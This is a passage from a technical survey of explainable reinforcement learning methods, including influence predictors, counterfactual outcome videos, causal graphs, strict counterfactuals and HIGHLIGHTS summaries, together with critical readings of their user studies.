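The predictors don't affect what the agent does, so they can't make it perform worse. They also work with any learning algorithm whose steps the designer can record. Alabdulkarim and colleagues preferred this design to reward decomposition, where the components are part of the agent. But a predictor can be wrong without changing any of the agent's choices. In Lin and colleagues' embedded self-predictions, by contrast, the agent computes its Q-values from the predictions that appear in the explanation.

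The name "experiential" is a slight overstatement. A predictor keeps a running estimate, as a Q-value does, so it helps show which outcomes make up a value but doesn't identify the experience that produced the estimate.

### From two paths to a sentence

When a user proposes a different action, the program simulates two runs. One follows the agent's policy from the current state. The other starts with the user's action and then returns to the agent's policy. The user can also specify a longer sequence of actions. Simulating these runs requires a simulator or a good learned model of the environment.

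The program then looks up each predictor's highest value in every state along a path and averages these values over the path. In the 2022 version, it works down a list until something applies:

1. If the average for danger is higher on the user's path, the explanation names the danger.
2. If the average for the goal is lower on the user's path, it names the goal.
3. If the user's path costs more, it gives the cost as the reason.
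4. Otherwise, it gives the lower final reward.

The wording comes from templates, and the designer supplies a phrase for each source of reward, such as "fall down stairs". In one explanation, participants read that if the agent went down, "it will pass through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles", and that going up "feels safer", which means only that one average is lower than another.

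Such a sentence can give the wrong reason. Suppose the robot at the junction can turn round at the foot of the stairs. If a user sends it up, it turns back there and never falls. But the predictor for falls uses a maximum, so it calculates values as if the robot will seek out a fall. The predictor's value is 0.2 × 10 = 2 at the foot of the stairs, 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at the junction, and zero in the lower corridor.

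The robot's own path has five states, the junction and four in the lower corridor, so it averages 1.8 / 5 = 0.36. The user's path goes to the junction, the foot of the stairs, the junction again and then the same four corridor states, so it averages (1.8 + 2 + 1.8) / 7 = 0.8. The risk of falling is zero on both paths, and going up is worse only because it takes two extra steps. But the user would read that going up leads through regions influenced by the stairs and that going down feels safer.

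*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an architecture, HRA, that also takes a separate maximum for each type of reward, which is why its agent walked into a wall in Cliffworld. The absolute value in an influence predictor reverses the error for penalties. HRA's value for falls is calculated as if the robot will do all it can to avoid falling, whereas an influence predictor is calculated as if it will do all it can to fall. Without the absolute value, the predictor would be zero wherever the robot could avoid the stairs, and it would give no warning of them. The error does less harm here than in HRA because it can mislead the user but not the agent.

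The average for falls would be zero on both of the robot's paths if the influence predictors used the agent's actual next action, as drQ does, and the program looked up the value of the action taken in each state instead of the highest value. The explanation would then move on to the goal or the cost, which is the true reason.

### Eighty-one people and a red triangle

The first study used MiniGrid, a library of simple grid worlds. The agent, a red triangle, has to cross a room to reach a green square. The room also contains coloured shapes, and stepping into a dangerous one brings a penalty and ends the run. Participants did not know which shapes were dangerous.

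Alabdulkarim and colleagues recruited 81 people online and showed each three rooms. In each room, participants predicted whether the agent would go up or down, and then saw its route. The researchers chose the dangerous shape after the first prediction so that the participant was always wrong. The same shape stayed dangerous in the other two rooms, and only those two predictions counted.

One group saw only the correct route. A second group also saw an experiential explanation, and a third saw the agent's average value along each of the two paths, which the researchers called a Q-value explanation. The fourth saw a heatmap of the highest value in each square. The table shows the group sizes implied by the published percentages.

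| Explanation | People | Second room correct | Third room correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 21 | 90.5% | 95.2% | 85.7% |
| Q-value | 21 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.7% |
| Heatmap | 19 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% |
| None | 20 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |

Seeing the correct route was quite informative on its own. More than half of the people who received no explanation got both predictions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

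Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant, and only barely. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025) report a chi-square statistic of 4.404 with three degrees of freedom in the journal version of the paper, which would give a p-value of about 0.22. But a comparison of two groups has one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. An exact test on the counts gives a similar result.

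The evidence from the comparison with Q-values is weaker. Eighteen of the 21 people given experiential explanations got both predictions right, compared with 14 of the 21 given Q-values. If the two kinds of explanation were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least four people more than a quarter of the time. The results therefore favor experiential explanations but don't establish that they lead to better predictions than Q-values.

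### What people thought of the explanations

The participants' opinions differed more clearly. The researchers judged from written comments that 81% of the experiential group had found the explanation useful, compared with 48% of the Q-value group and 32% of the heatmap group. Nobody in the experiential group called the explanation useless, but 38% of the Q-value group did. Participants also rated how well they understood the agent from the explanations on a five-point scale. Experiential explanations averaged 4.38, significantly higher than Q-values at 3.28 and heatmaps at 3.0. Ratings of trust did not improve.

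Participants also explained their predictions, so the researchers could check whether people used what they had been told. In the experiential group, 71% gave the kinds of reasons their explanation contained, compared with 28% for Q-values and 21% for heatmaps. One person in the Q-value group asked for the explanation to say "why exactly the agent went a given direction". Another wondered why one route had a higher rating and concluded that the other objects in the room mattered less than the direction. This was the wrong lesson, since participants needed to learn about the dangerous objects.

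The 71% figure warrants some caution because the measure favours experiential explanations. Participants counted as using an experiential explanation if they mentioned a coloured shape, even though people who had received no explanation often mentioned the shapes too. To count as using a Q-value explanation, they had to refer to higher or lower rewards, which is a less natural way to talk about a triangle crossing a room.

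High ratings are also poor evidence that an explanation works. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that ratings reveal users' opinions but not whether an explanation helps with a given problem. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, participants rated two kinds of explanation almost equally for understanding, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5, but their answers were correct 53.0% of the time with one and 28.7% with the other. Gyevnar and Towers recommend objective tasks, such as predicting the agent's next action, but warn that the answers can be easy to guess. The MiniGrid task had this weakness because participants had only two directions to choose from.

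### What the Q-value group saw

The Q-value group saw the agent's values averaged over whole paths. In one example, participants were told that the average was 9.85 if the agent went up and 9.69 if it went down. These averages are not a Q-value contrast, Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), which compares two actions in one state.

The difference between two paths' average values can be far from the true Q-value contrast. In the robot's first building, the values of the five states on the lower route are 6.561, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, which average 8.19. On a climb without a fall, the values are 6.561 at the junction, 5.2 at the foot of the stairs and 10 at the top, which average 7.25. The averages differ by 0.94, about half the true contrast of 1.881. They include how values change later on each path, which has little to do with the choice at the junction.

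The agent was also an actor-critic, so it did not use values of this kind to select its actions. The study therefore tests the effect of showing people the agent's values, and only indirectly tests the contrast that a Q-learner computes when it acts.

A proper contrast probably would not have done much better, though. The participants had to learn which shape was dangerous, and a difference between two numbers does not contain that information. They had just seen the agent go up, and from 9.85 and 9.69 they could conclude only that it preferred to do so.

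The same fact may make the experiential explanations look stronger than they are. They named the dangerous shapes, so anyone who remembered that blue squares were dangerous had most of what they needed for the next room. A note reading "blue squares are dangerous", written without influence predictors, might have worked just as well. The study would have needed a group given such a note to show that comparing the two paths added anything.

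### A harder game

The 2025 version adds a second study, set in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent, called Jade, has to collect materials and build tools in the right order to reach a diamond. It had 15 influence predictors, for achievements such as collecting wood and for things to avoid, such as making weapons. The researchers changed the pictures so that nobody could rely on knowledge of Minecraft. For instance, trees became rocks and zombies became ducks.

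The explanations focused on what would happen soon after each option. In one example, Jade chose to get wood from a sparse forest and would next prioritize building a table and a stone pickaxe. In the dense forest, it would have had to look after its health and avoid zombies. A second group of participants saw only the values of the states reached after each option, such as 6.99 for the sparse forest and 5.59 for the dense one. These values are closer to a comparison of two choices than the path averages in MiniGrid were.

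Each of the 96 participants made a first prediction, saw an explanation if their group received one, and then made a prediction about a later decision.

| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 40.6% | 71.9% |
| Agent's values | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| None | 37.5% | 34.4% |

This time, participants who received experiential explanations did significantly better than both other groups. Those who saw the agent's values did not improve. The experiential group was also better at ranking what mattered to the agent for each option, with an average squared error of 1.19, compared with 3.09 for the group that saw the values and 3.63 for the group that received no explanation.

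The main weakness is how the researchers decided which answers were correct. The correct option was the one that matched the influence predictor with the highest value, so the answers came from the same models as the explanations. Septon and colleagues had a similar problem when they used Q-values to determine the correct answers about Pacman agents. In the MiniGrid study, the ranking task was even closer to the explanations, which had already listed the top influences for each option.

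Alabdulkarim and colleagues reply that the explanations did not simply give the answers away. Only 42.7% of the experiential group's written reasons relied on the explanation alone, and the rest added other information. The later decision also differed from the one the explanation described. This is a fair defence, but it would be stronger if the agent's observed behaviour had determined which answers were right.

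Some participants still wanted to know more. One complained that the descriptions covered what Jade was doing, "but not necessarily why". Another answered every question correctly but said they couldn't make sense of Jade's motivation without knowing its goal.

In Crafter, the groups' ratings hardly differed, even though their predictions did. In MiniGrid, understandability ratings differed clearly between experiential and Q-value explanations, but predictions did not differ significantly. A researcher with only the ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which study showed the larger benefit.

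### Another test of values alone

*xSRL* (2024) gives some independent support for the view that values alone are not much help. Its 270 participants watched an agent travel to a goal past obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. Some saw values for expected reward and collision risk at particular moments, others saw a graph summarising the agent's whole policy, and others saw both. Participants answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would arrive safely.

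| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agents | Correct, agents with a safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Two values | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The two values did worst, even though one of them was labeled with the name of a danger. Adding them to the graph made no difference for unprotected agents and a small difference for protected agents. Every group received an explanation, so the results don't show whether the two values are better than no explanation.

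### Do the predictors match the agent?

An explanation that helps people predict an agent's actions could still be wrong about why it acts. Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked faithfulness in MiniGrid by adding up the positive predictors for each action, subtracting the negative ones, and comparing the highest-scoring action with the agent's choice. The two matched 72% of the time. When the researchers trained a classifier to predict the action from the predictors' values, the match rate rose to 76%.

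Agreement was higher where the predictors' values were large. It was 83% where the values exceeded 0.1 and passed 90% at higher thresholds. The researchers conclude that the predictors are most faithful when decisions matter most. They reason that the agent visits important states more often in training, so the predictors learn more about them.

The difference in discount factors may be another explanation. The agent used 0.99 and the MiniGrid predictors used 0.5. After ten steps of delay, a reward keeps about 90% of its value for the agent but only 0.1% for a predictor. The predictors' values are therefore large only close to a reward, where the best move is usually obvious. The agent may choose between two routes across a room well before it gets that close, so high agreement next to the goal is weak evidence that the predictors have captured the reason for such a choice.

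In Crafter, the researchers added up the predictors' values for each state and compared the total with the agent's own value. Over nine runs with different starting points, the average error was only 3.13%. The error was low partly because the predictors here used the same discount factor as the agent and learned from its current behaviour, so they estimated something much closer to the reward of each type that the agent would collect.

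A small error in the total can hide large errors in the parts. The diamond was worth 50 points, while every other achievement was worth between −1 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, a diamond 50 steps away adds about 3.8 to the agent's value. The diamond predictor could supply most of the total for much of a run, even if the predictor for wood or zombies was badly wrong. The predictors for these smaller rewards provide most of the detail in the explanations.

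The total also describes a state, whereas a user wants to compare actions, and the differences between actions can be small. The two averages in the MiniGrid example, 9.85 and 9.69, differ by less than 2%, so a 3% error in either could reverse their order. When the researchers used the Crafter predictors to choose actions, the choices matched the agent's 73.35% of the time, despite the much smaller error in the total. A trained classifier reached 60.7% over all 11 actions, far above the 9% expected from guessing, but guessing is an easy standard to beat if the agent uses some actions much more than others.

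The sentences that people read come from averages along two paths, and these figures also don't test those sentences. A more direct check would be to remove the obstacle an explanation names and see whether the agent changes its route.

### Acting on an explanation

The case for experiential explanations began with an example of a user who could block off the stairs, but participants in both studies only made predictions and rankings and were never asked to change anything. To redirect an agent, a user needs to know more than that it avoids blue squares. In the robot's first building, for example, the explanation would mention the stairs but not that the robot will climb them only if a handrail cuts the risk of falling below 9%.

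Some of the same researchers later turned to this problem in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). Their method generates a picture of how the world should have looked for the agent to take the action the user wanted. In a study of 70 people, the pictures helped participants identify what had gone wrong when an agent failed to make coffee. The control group saw the same video and snapshots without the generated pictures, so the study doesn't show whether the pictures work better than showing people the agent's values. The researchers only hypothesized that people could use the pictures to control an agent by changing its surroundings.

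## Showing what each action leads to: the highway driving studies

An experiential explanation simulates two runs and summarizes them in a sentence. The program could instead show people both runs and let them compare what happens. Researchers at the Technion in Israel tested this with videos of a simulated car on a highway, comparing the videos with reward bars and also testing the two together.

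### The runs behind the number

A Q-value is already an average over runs of this kind. Anyone with a simulator can therefore estimate it by starting many rollouts with action a, following the policy afterwards, and averaging the returns. This is a Monte Carlo method, and Drake University's *RL monte carlo methods* points out that the simulator only has to produce sample transitions, not their probabilities. With enough rollouts of each action,

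Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) ≈ average return after a − average return after b

Each rollout shows one of the possible futures that are averaged to give the Q-value. A single future is easier to picture than an average, but it can suggest the wrong ranking. In the robot's first building, the lower route has the higher Q-value, yet four climbs in five turn out better than the lower route. The average of five climbs beats the lower route only if none of them ends in a fall, which happens about a third of the time. With ten climbs, it happens 11% of the time.

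The estimate also requires complete runs, because a video that stops early leaves out all later reward unless the program adds the value of the last state.

### Consequences in the user's words

Many agents work with lists of numbers that would mean nothing to a viewer, whereas a robot on some stairs is easy to recognise. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, proposed translating simulated states and actions into terms that users know. In their example, an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. Trained classifiers turn its coordinates and surroundings into descriptions such as "next to the monster", and the designer marks each outcome as good or bad.

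Users can ask about a whole course of action. They might want to know why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. To simulate the alternative, the method adds a bonus Q_I to the learned Q-values of the actions the user named:

Q_f(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)

The simulated agent then chooses actions using Q_f. The bonus shrinks with distance from the present state, so the agent does what the user asked at first and gradually returns to its own policy. At the junction, the robot would go up only if the bonus for doing so exceeded the Q-value contrast of 1.881. The paper's formula calculates the bonus from the difference in immediate rewards, which is zero at the junction, so the formula would need adjusting there.

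After simulating both policies, the program lists the outcomes that occur on the agent's path but not on the user's. It can also list all the outcomes that occur on only one of the two paths.

When chance affects the transitions, the program can follow the most likely one at each step. On the stairs, this would hide the reason for the robot's choice. The robot will most likely stay upright on each climb, so the simulated upper route would reach the prize two steps sooner. The translation could still mention a 20% chance of falling. Van der Waa and colleagues also suggest building a chain of possible states instead of a single path.

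In a pilot study, 82 people compared pairs of explanations and chose the one they found most helpful for understanding the agent. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's policy to those of a single action, and they liked explanations with plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the best next move in this grid was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The pilot did not test how well people understood the agent.

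### Why not build barracks?

A simulated path shows the order of events but not which events caused others. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adds the causes with an action influence graph. The designer draws a node for each important quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity affects another, and labels the arrow with the action responsible. The graph for a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II has nine quantities, including the numbers of supply depots, barracks and soldiers. During training, the program learns equations for the size of each effect.

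To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from it to the reward and reports only the beginning and end of the chain. For a "why not" question, it also follows the chain from the action the user asked about and looks for differences between the two. When a user asks why the agent isn't building barracks, the answer is that it is more desirable to have more supply depots, as the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

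This answer is weaker than it looks because the goal doesn't meet Lipton's difference condition. In the graph, barracks lead to the same goal, since they also affect how many soldiers the agent can train. The useful contrast is that the agent has one depot, while the conditions the program calculates for building barracks include three depots, but the sentence given to the user leaves out both numbers.

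The explanations nevertheless helped people predict the agent. Madumal and colleagues divided 120 participants into four equal groups. Participants watched five clips of the game, then predicted the agent's next action in eight more. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score |
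|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Quantities the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants shown the simpler causal graph did significantly better than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the list of quantities (p = 0.034). Those shown the detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group, so the extra detail showed no clear benefit. None of the explanations significantly affected trust.

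In their own strategy game, Anderson and colleagues had found no reliable improvement in people's predictions when reward bars were shown. The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but Madumal and colleagues' result shows that explanations of single choices can help people predict later ones.

The main drawback is that the designer must know the causal graph beforehand. The graph also describes how actions change the game, which may not be how the agent chooses between them. As a check, the researchers used the learned equations to predict the agent's actions. The best version was right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57% of the time for a two-legged walking robot.

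### One forced action, then the usual policy

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, need neither a causal graph nor classifiers. Their method, COViz (Counterfactual Outcome Visualization), shows what the agent does next to what it would have done after a different action:

1. At each state in a simulated drive, the program notes the agent's preferred action and its second-best action.
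2. It forces the agent to take the second-best action once and then lets the usual policy resume, recording seven steps.
3. It returns the simulator to the original state and continues with the preferred action.
4. It shows both paths in one video. A red rectangle marks the alternative car, which moves away from the real one as their paths diverge.

Amitai and colleagues use the second-best action as the foil because they assume it is the most relevant alternative. The user may have a different action in mind, but the designer can change the foil to the worst action or to one the user picks.

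The car drives on a highway with several lanes and other vehicles. At each step it can speed up, slow down, move left, move right or do nothing. It has no destination, so drivers with different priorities can all behave reasonably. The researchers trained three, with these rewards:

| Agent | Changing lanes | High speed | Right-hand lane | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | −3 |
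| 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 | −3 |

Participants saw four scenes of each agent and then judged, for pairs of rewards, which one the agent prioritized. Some saw COViz videos, some saw reward bars for the chosen action and the foil, and some saw both. A control group saw only ordinary video summaries of the agent's driving.

### Better answers from an unpopular combination

The first study had 115 participants after exclusions, each of whom saw one kind of explanation. The second had 49 participants, each of whom saw all three kinds, with a different agent for each kind. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

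| Explanation | People in first study | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 27 | 0.31 | Not tested |
| COViz videos | 30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 31 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Videos and bars | 27 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, the combination did significantly better than either part alone (p < 0.001). Videos and bars did not differ significantly in either study. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice could have helped them, but the first study doesn't have this problem and gave almost the same result.

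The improvement was largest for Agent 1. Its reward for using the right-hand lane is hard to distinguish from its reward for changing lanes, presumably because a car often has to change lanes to reach that lane. The videos show the manoeuvre, and the bars show which reward the agent expects from it. One participant wrote that the two together had helped, "but separately I was a lot more confused".

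People did not like the combination, however, even though it worked best. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked it last, while 28 ranked the videos first. Amitai and colleagues think it may have demanded too much attention. Ratings of satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation. In the first study, the ordinary summaries had the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, although they produced the fewest correct answers.

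Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, report the same pattern for an earlier version of the method. In studies of 90 and 50 people, videos and bars together worked better than either alone. These studies may overlap with the later ones, so they may not be independent support.

The task also limits what the results show. Participants inferred an agent's general priorities, which is different from understanding why it made a particular choice, and they did not have to predict what a car would do next. Reward bars suit questions about priorities, as they did in the 2022 study of drivers and Pacman agents. In the highway studies, the bars covered only the three positive rewards, so no bar represented avoiding a collision.

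### Why large Q-value gaps made poor videos

The researchers had to choose four scenes to show. In the scenes with the largest gap between the Q-values of the best action and another action, the two paths were almost identical. The car had a strong incentive to return to its original path after the forced action, and it did. This gap is a common measure of a state's importance, so it had seemed a natural way to choose the scenes.

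Splitting the Q-value contrast at the end of the video shows how a large gap can go with such similar paths. For a video of seven steps,

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = expected difference in rewards during the video + γ⁷ × expected difference in value between the final states

Rewards during the video are discounted as usual. If the car loses some reward by leaving its lane and then quickly returns, the difference in rewards can be large even though the final states are nearly the same. A large difference therefore shows that the forced action reduces reward, but not that its effects last.

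For the main studies, Amitai and colleagues instead chose scenes by the difference in value between the two final states. This measure leaves out the rewards collected on the way and favours scenes in which one action has a lasting effect. They also tested scenes chosen at random from the agent's drives. All three explanations were useful for the informative scenes and did not differ significantly, but only the combination did better than chance for the less informative ones.

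Choosing better scenes doesn't help a user who asks about one where the car can easily recover. The same problem arises with the robot that can turn round at the foot of the stairs. A video would show the same short detour that its Q-value for going up is based on, not the upper route the visitor asked about.

Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of one. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) tests one, two and three deviations, and rules out deviating actions that would lead back to the original path. If the program forced the robot to continue up the stairs, the visitor would see the danger. But the greedy robot compares Q-values that allow it to turn back, so the longer deviation would answer the visitor's question but describe a comparison the robot never made.

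### Asking about behaviour and whole policies

TalkToAgent, the language-model system that explains an agent controlling four water tanks, gives users several ways to specify a longer alternative. For example, they can ask what would happen if a pump stayed at 2.5 volts for a certain time. The system simulates that period and then returns control to the trained agent.

Users can also describe a style of control, such as "conservative" or "aggressive". A language model turns the description into a number α, which changes the agent's sequence of actions by the rule

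new action now = new action before + α × (agent's action now − new action before)

If the agent raises a pump from 2 to 4 volts and keeps it there, a conservative version with α = 0.3 raises it to 2.6 volts, then to 3.02, and gradually approaches 4. With α = 1.5, the pump overshoots to 5 volts and then drops to 3.5. The rule makes the actions smoother or sharper, but a pump controller trained to be cautious might behave quite differently.

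For an even broader comparison, the user can name another policy, such as a controller that only switches the pumps between two settings. One language model writes the code for this policy, another checks that the code does what the user asked, and a third helps correct errors. In tests with ten such requests, repeated seven times, the correction step reduced both the number of attempts and the number of failures.

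One example shows why simulating the alternative is useful. After a change of target, the water in one tank first moved the wrong way, and the user asked what would happen if the agent did the opposite. The simulation showed that this would immediately fix the temporary error in the first tank but make the same problem worse in another tank and worsen control overall.

Kim and colleagues trained this agent with an actor-critic method. Simulated runs suit such an agent because they use the policy it follows and don't need Q-values. But the researchers did not test whether the longer alternatives help users, so the evidence from people still covers only single forced actions.

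### New luck or the same luck

COViz and TalkToAgent both call their alternatives counterfactual, but the word also has a stricter meaning. Rawat (2026) distinguishes the two in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. A fresh simulation shows what could happen if the agent took another action, while a strict counterfactual starts from a run that has already happened and keeps its chance events the same. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) infer the chance events from what happened, change the action, and work out the new result with those events fixed. Their motivating question is whether a patient who died in hospital would have survived with a different treatment.

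Suppose the robot can climb the stairs fast, with a 20% risk of falling, or slowly, with a 10% risk. It climbs fast and falls. A fresh simulation of a slow climb still gives a 10% chance of falling, because it doesn't take this fall into account. The two percentages aren't enough to answer the strict counterfactual question of whether this particular fall would still have happened had the robot climbed slowly.

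- If slow climbs fail only on stairs slippery enough to defeat fast ones too, half of the falls would still have happened.
- If unrelated accidents cause the falls at each speed, the chance is 10%.
- If slow climbs fail only on days when fast ones are safe, the chance is zero.

All three possibilities give the same risks of 20% and 10%, so no number of trial climbs at each speed could tell them apart. Oberst and Sontag show that the problem remains even when someone knows every transition probability and reward. An answer requires an assumption about how chance works. One such assumption, monotonicity, means here that going slowly never causes a fall that going fast would have avoided, and it gives an answer of one half.

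For events with more than two possible results, they propose a similar rule. If changing the action makes another result less likely relative to the observed one, that result cannot replace the observed one. To apply this rule, their program adds a random number to the logarithm of each result's probability and picks the result with the highest total. It then infers which random numbers could have produced the observed result and reuses them with the probabilities for the new action. The rule is plausible, but it cannot be tested with data.

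Comparisons between actions are much clearer when the simulations share the same chance events. If the program simulates a fast and a slow climb separately, only the slow one ends in a fall in 8% of pairs (0.1 × 0.8), which makes the safer method look worse. With shared chance events and monotonicity, this never happens. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) use shared chance events to train agents, because separate simulations mix an action's effect with luck. They also find that when the effects of actions are easier to predict than the rest of the environment, a model can learn to edit an observed run more easily than to predict a new one. *WhatIf* (2026) uses shared chance events with robots that handle objects, to estimate the probability that an action causes harm in a particular case.

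Other researchers use strict counterfactuals to look for improvements. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, take a recorded run and find the best alternative that changes at most k of its actions. Saulières counts only six works that, like this one, compare an agent's sequence of actions with an alternative. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the search to actions that can take any value in a range, such as a dose or a voltage. These methods show how a run could have gone better, which may have little to do with why the agent acted as it did.

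The agent chooses before it knows how chance events will turn out, so one strict counterfactual is a poor explanation of its choice. On most days, that counterfactual would make the robot's choice of the lower corridor look like a mistake. Averaging over all possible runs removes this problem. Oberst and Sontag prove that strict counterfactuals then give the same expected reward as fresh simulations, so the Q-value contrast doesn't change. A program that shows several pairs of videos could therefore use the same chance events for both videos in a pair and different ones for each new pair. COViz returns to the same state before simulating each path, but its published steps don't require both paths to have the same chance events after that.

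### When a full description is easier

All of these methods assume people understand an action better when they can compare it with something. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this assumption for descriptions of a whole policy. Participants had to predict which way a player called Bob would move in a maze. A complete description was a diagram of yes-or-no questions that ended in Bob's move. A contrastive description used the same kind of diagram, but some of its branches ended by saying that Bob does the same as Alice. Participants had already memorised Alice's rule, to go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if something blocked the way.

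The researchers varied the size of both diagrams. The small ones had four or five endings and the large ones had nine or ten.

| Complete description | Contrastive description | Faster | Felt easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference |

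The contrastive description never did significantly better, even when it was about half the size. Accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the four cases. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind took extra effort, and that the contrastive description might do better if the complete one were too large to follow.

The study excluded 36 of its 87 participants because they failed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with such diagrams. Bob's rules were also random. Participants could learn where Bob differed from Alice, but there was no reason for the difference, and a reason is what someone who asks "why this rather than that?" normally wants. The result is therefore better evidence against making people remember a foil than against comparing two actions. COViz shows both paths at once, so people don't have to remember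 the foil.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reported results more favourable to contrast, but for a different kind of agent: programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs and goals. Contrastive explanations were significantly shorter than full ones, and people who received them reported more trust and better understanding. In some scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident that the system was behaving correctly than people given a full one. Most of these measures are participants' own judgments, and the study used only two simple scenarios. The paper recommends letting users name the foil, the alternative action they expected. This seems sound, since contrasting the action with one they never expected gives them more to read without answering their question.

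### What the viewer has to infer

Even when the foil is right, a video shows an action's consequences but not which of them led the agent to choose it. Septon, Amitai and Amir acknowledge that their videos do not explicitly answer the "why" question and leave viewers to infer the agent's preferences. Suppose the car moves into the right-hand lane and then speeds up, while on the alternative path it stays behind a slow vehicle. The chosen path includes a lane change, a higher speed and time in the right-hand lane, and the researchers' agents earned rewards for all three. An agent that gave most weight to any one of them could have produced the same video.

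The robot's visitor would have similar trouble, because rewards aren't visible. In the building without stairs, the two videos would show the robot collecting a prize at the end of each corridor, sooner in the upper one. The robot's choice of the longer route would look like a mistake to a visitor who didn't know that the upper prize was worth only 5.78.

Reward bars supply some of this missing information, which is probably why people did much better when they saw bars as well as videos. The bars can also include rewards that arrive after a video ends. If the stairs were on the tenth step of the upper corridor, a seven-step video would show no fall on either walk, but the bars would still include the expected penalty for falling.

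## Pointing to recorded behaviour and training data: trace-based explanations

A trace is a sequence of states, actions and rewards recorded while an agent ran, unlike the highway videos, which simulated something the car did not do. Some researchers show people selected episodes of the trained agent's behaviour. Others search the agent's training episodes for those that led to a particular decision.

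### Five clips of a Pac-Man player

Hours of recorded driving may contain only a few decisions worth watching. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use the agent's Q-values to find them. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

Saulières credits this measure to Clouse's 1996 work. The robot has only two actions at the junction, so the junction's importance equals the Q-value contrast, 1.881. Here the contrast determines what the viewer sees but does not by itself explain the robot's choice. It is 1.881 in both of the robot's buildings, so the program would pick the same moment in each and leave the viewer to work out why the robot goes down.

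In the experiments, HIGHLIGHTS processes 50 simulated games, keeps the five most important states, and cuts a 40-step clip around each. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar one already chosen, so that the video doesn't show five nearly identical escapes from a ghost.

Amir and Amir tested the clips with three Ms. Pacman agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants watched clips of two agents, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned a small bonus if they picked the better player. In the first study, of 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of the agent's play, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. In a second study, of 48 people, the more varied clips helped participants choose between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, which were the hardest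 pair to tell apart.

These results are good evidence that Q-value gaps help people judge how well an agent plays, but nobody in the studies had to explain a move. The measure also has known weaknesses. Amir and Amir point out that it makes little sense when there are many actions, because the worst action may be one that no agent would consider. A poorly trained agent may also fail to recognise the states that matter. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a version that compares the best action with the second-best. In a small Pac-Man game, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the original gap picked out states right next to the food, where moving away is a bad mistake but a player hardly needs guidance. The COViz researchers had a similar problem, as large gaps led them to scenes where the car soon recovered.

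Viewers also have to interpret the clips. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that users sometimes could not tell which part of the behaviour a clip was meant to highlight. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) instead had a language model write a summary of 50 recorded episodes. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, and one complained that when the agent in a video goes wrong, "you don't know what causes it". But the text did not make people significantly better at matching a summary to the right agent. The language model received only the rewards and captions of the agent's observations and actions, so any causes it gave were its own interpretation. One summary said that an agent frequently checked for walls, a claim rejected by every expert who reviewed it.

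The main difficulty for the robot's visitor is that a trained greedy robot chooses to go down every time, so no recording of its behaviour contains a fall. Every clip would show it walking along a safe corridor.

### Is the best run the most explanatory?

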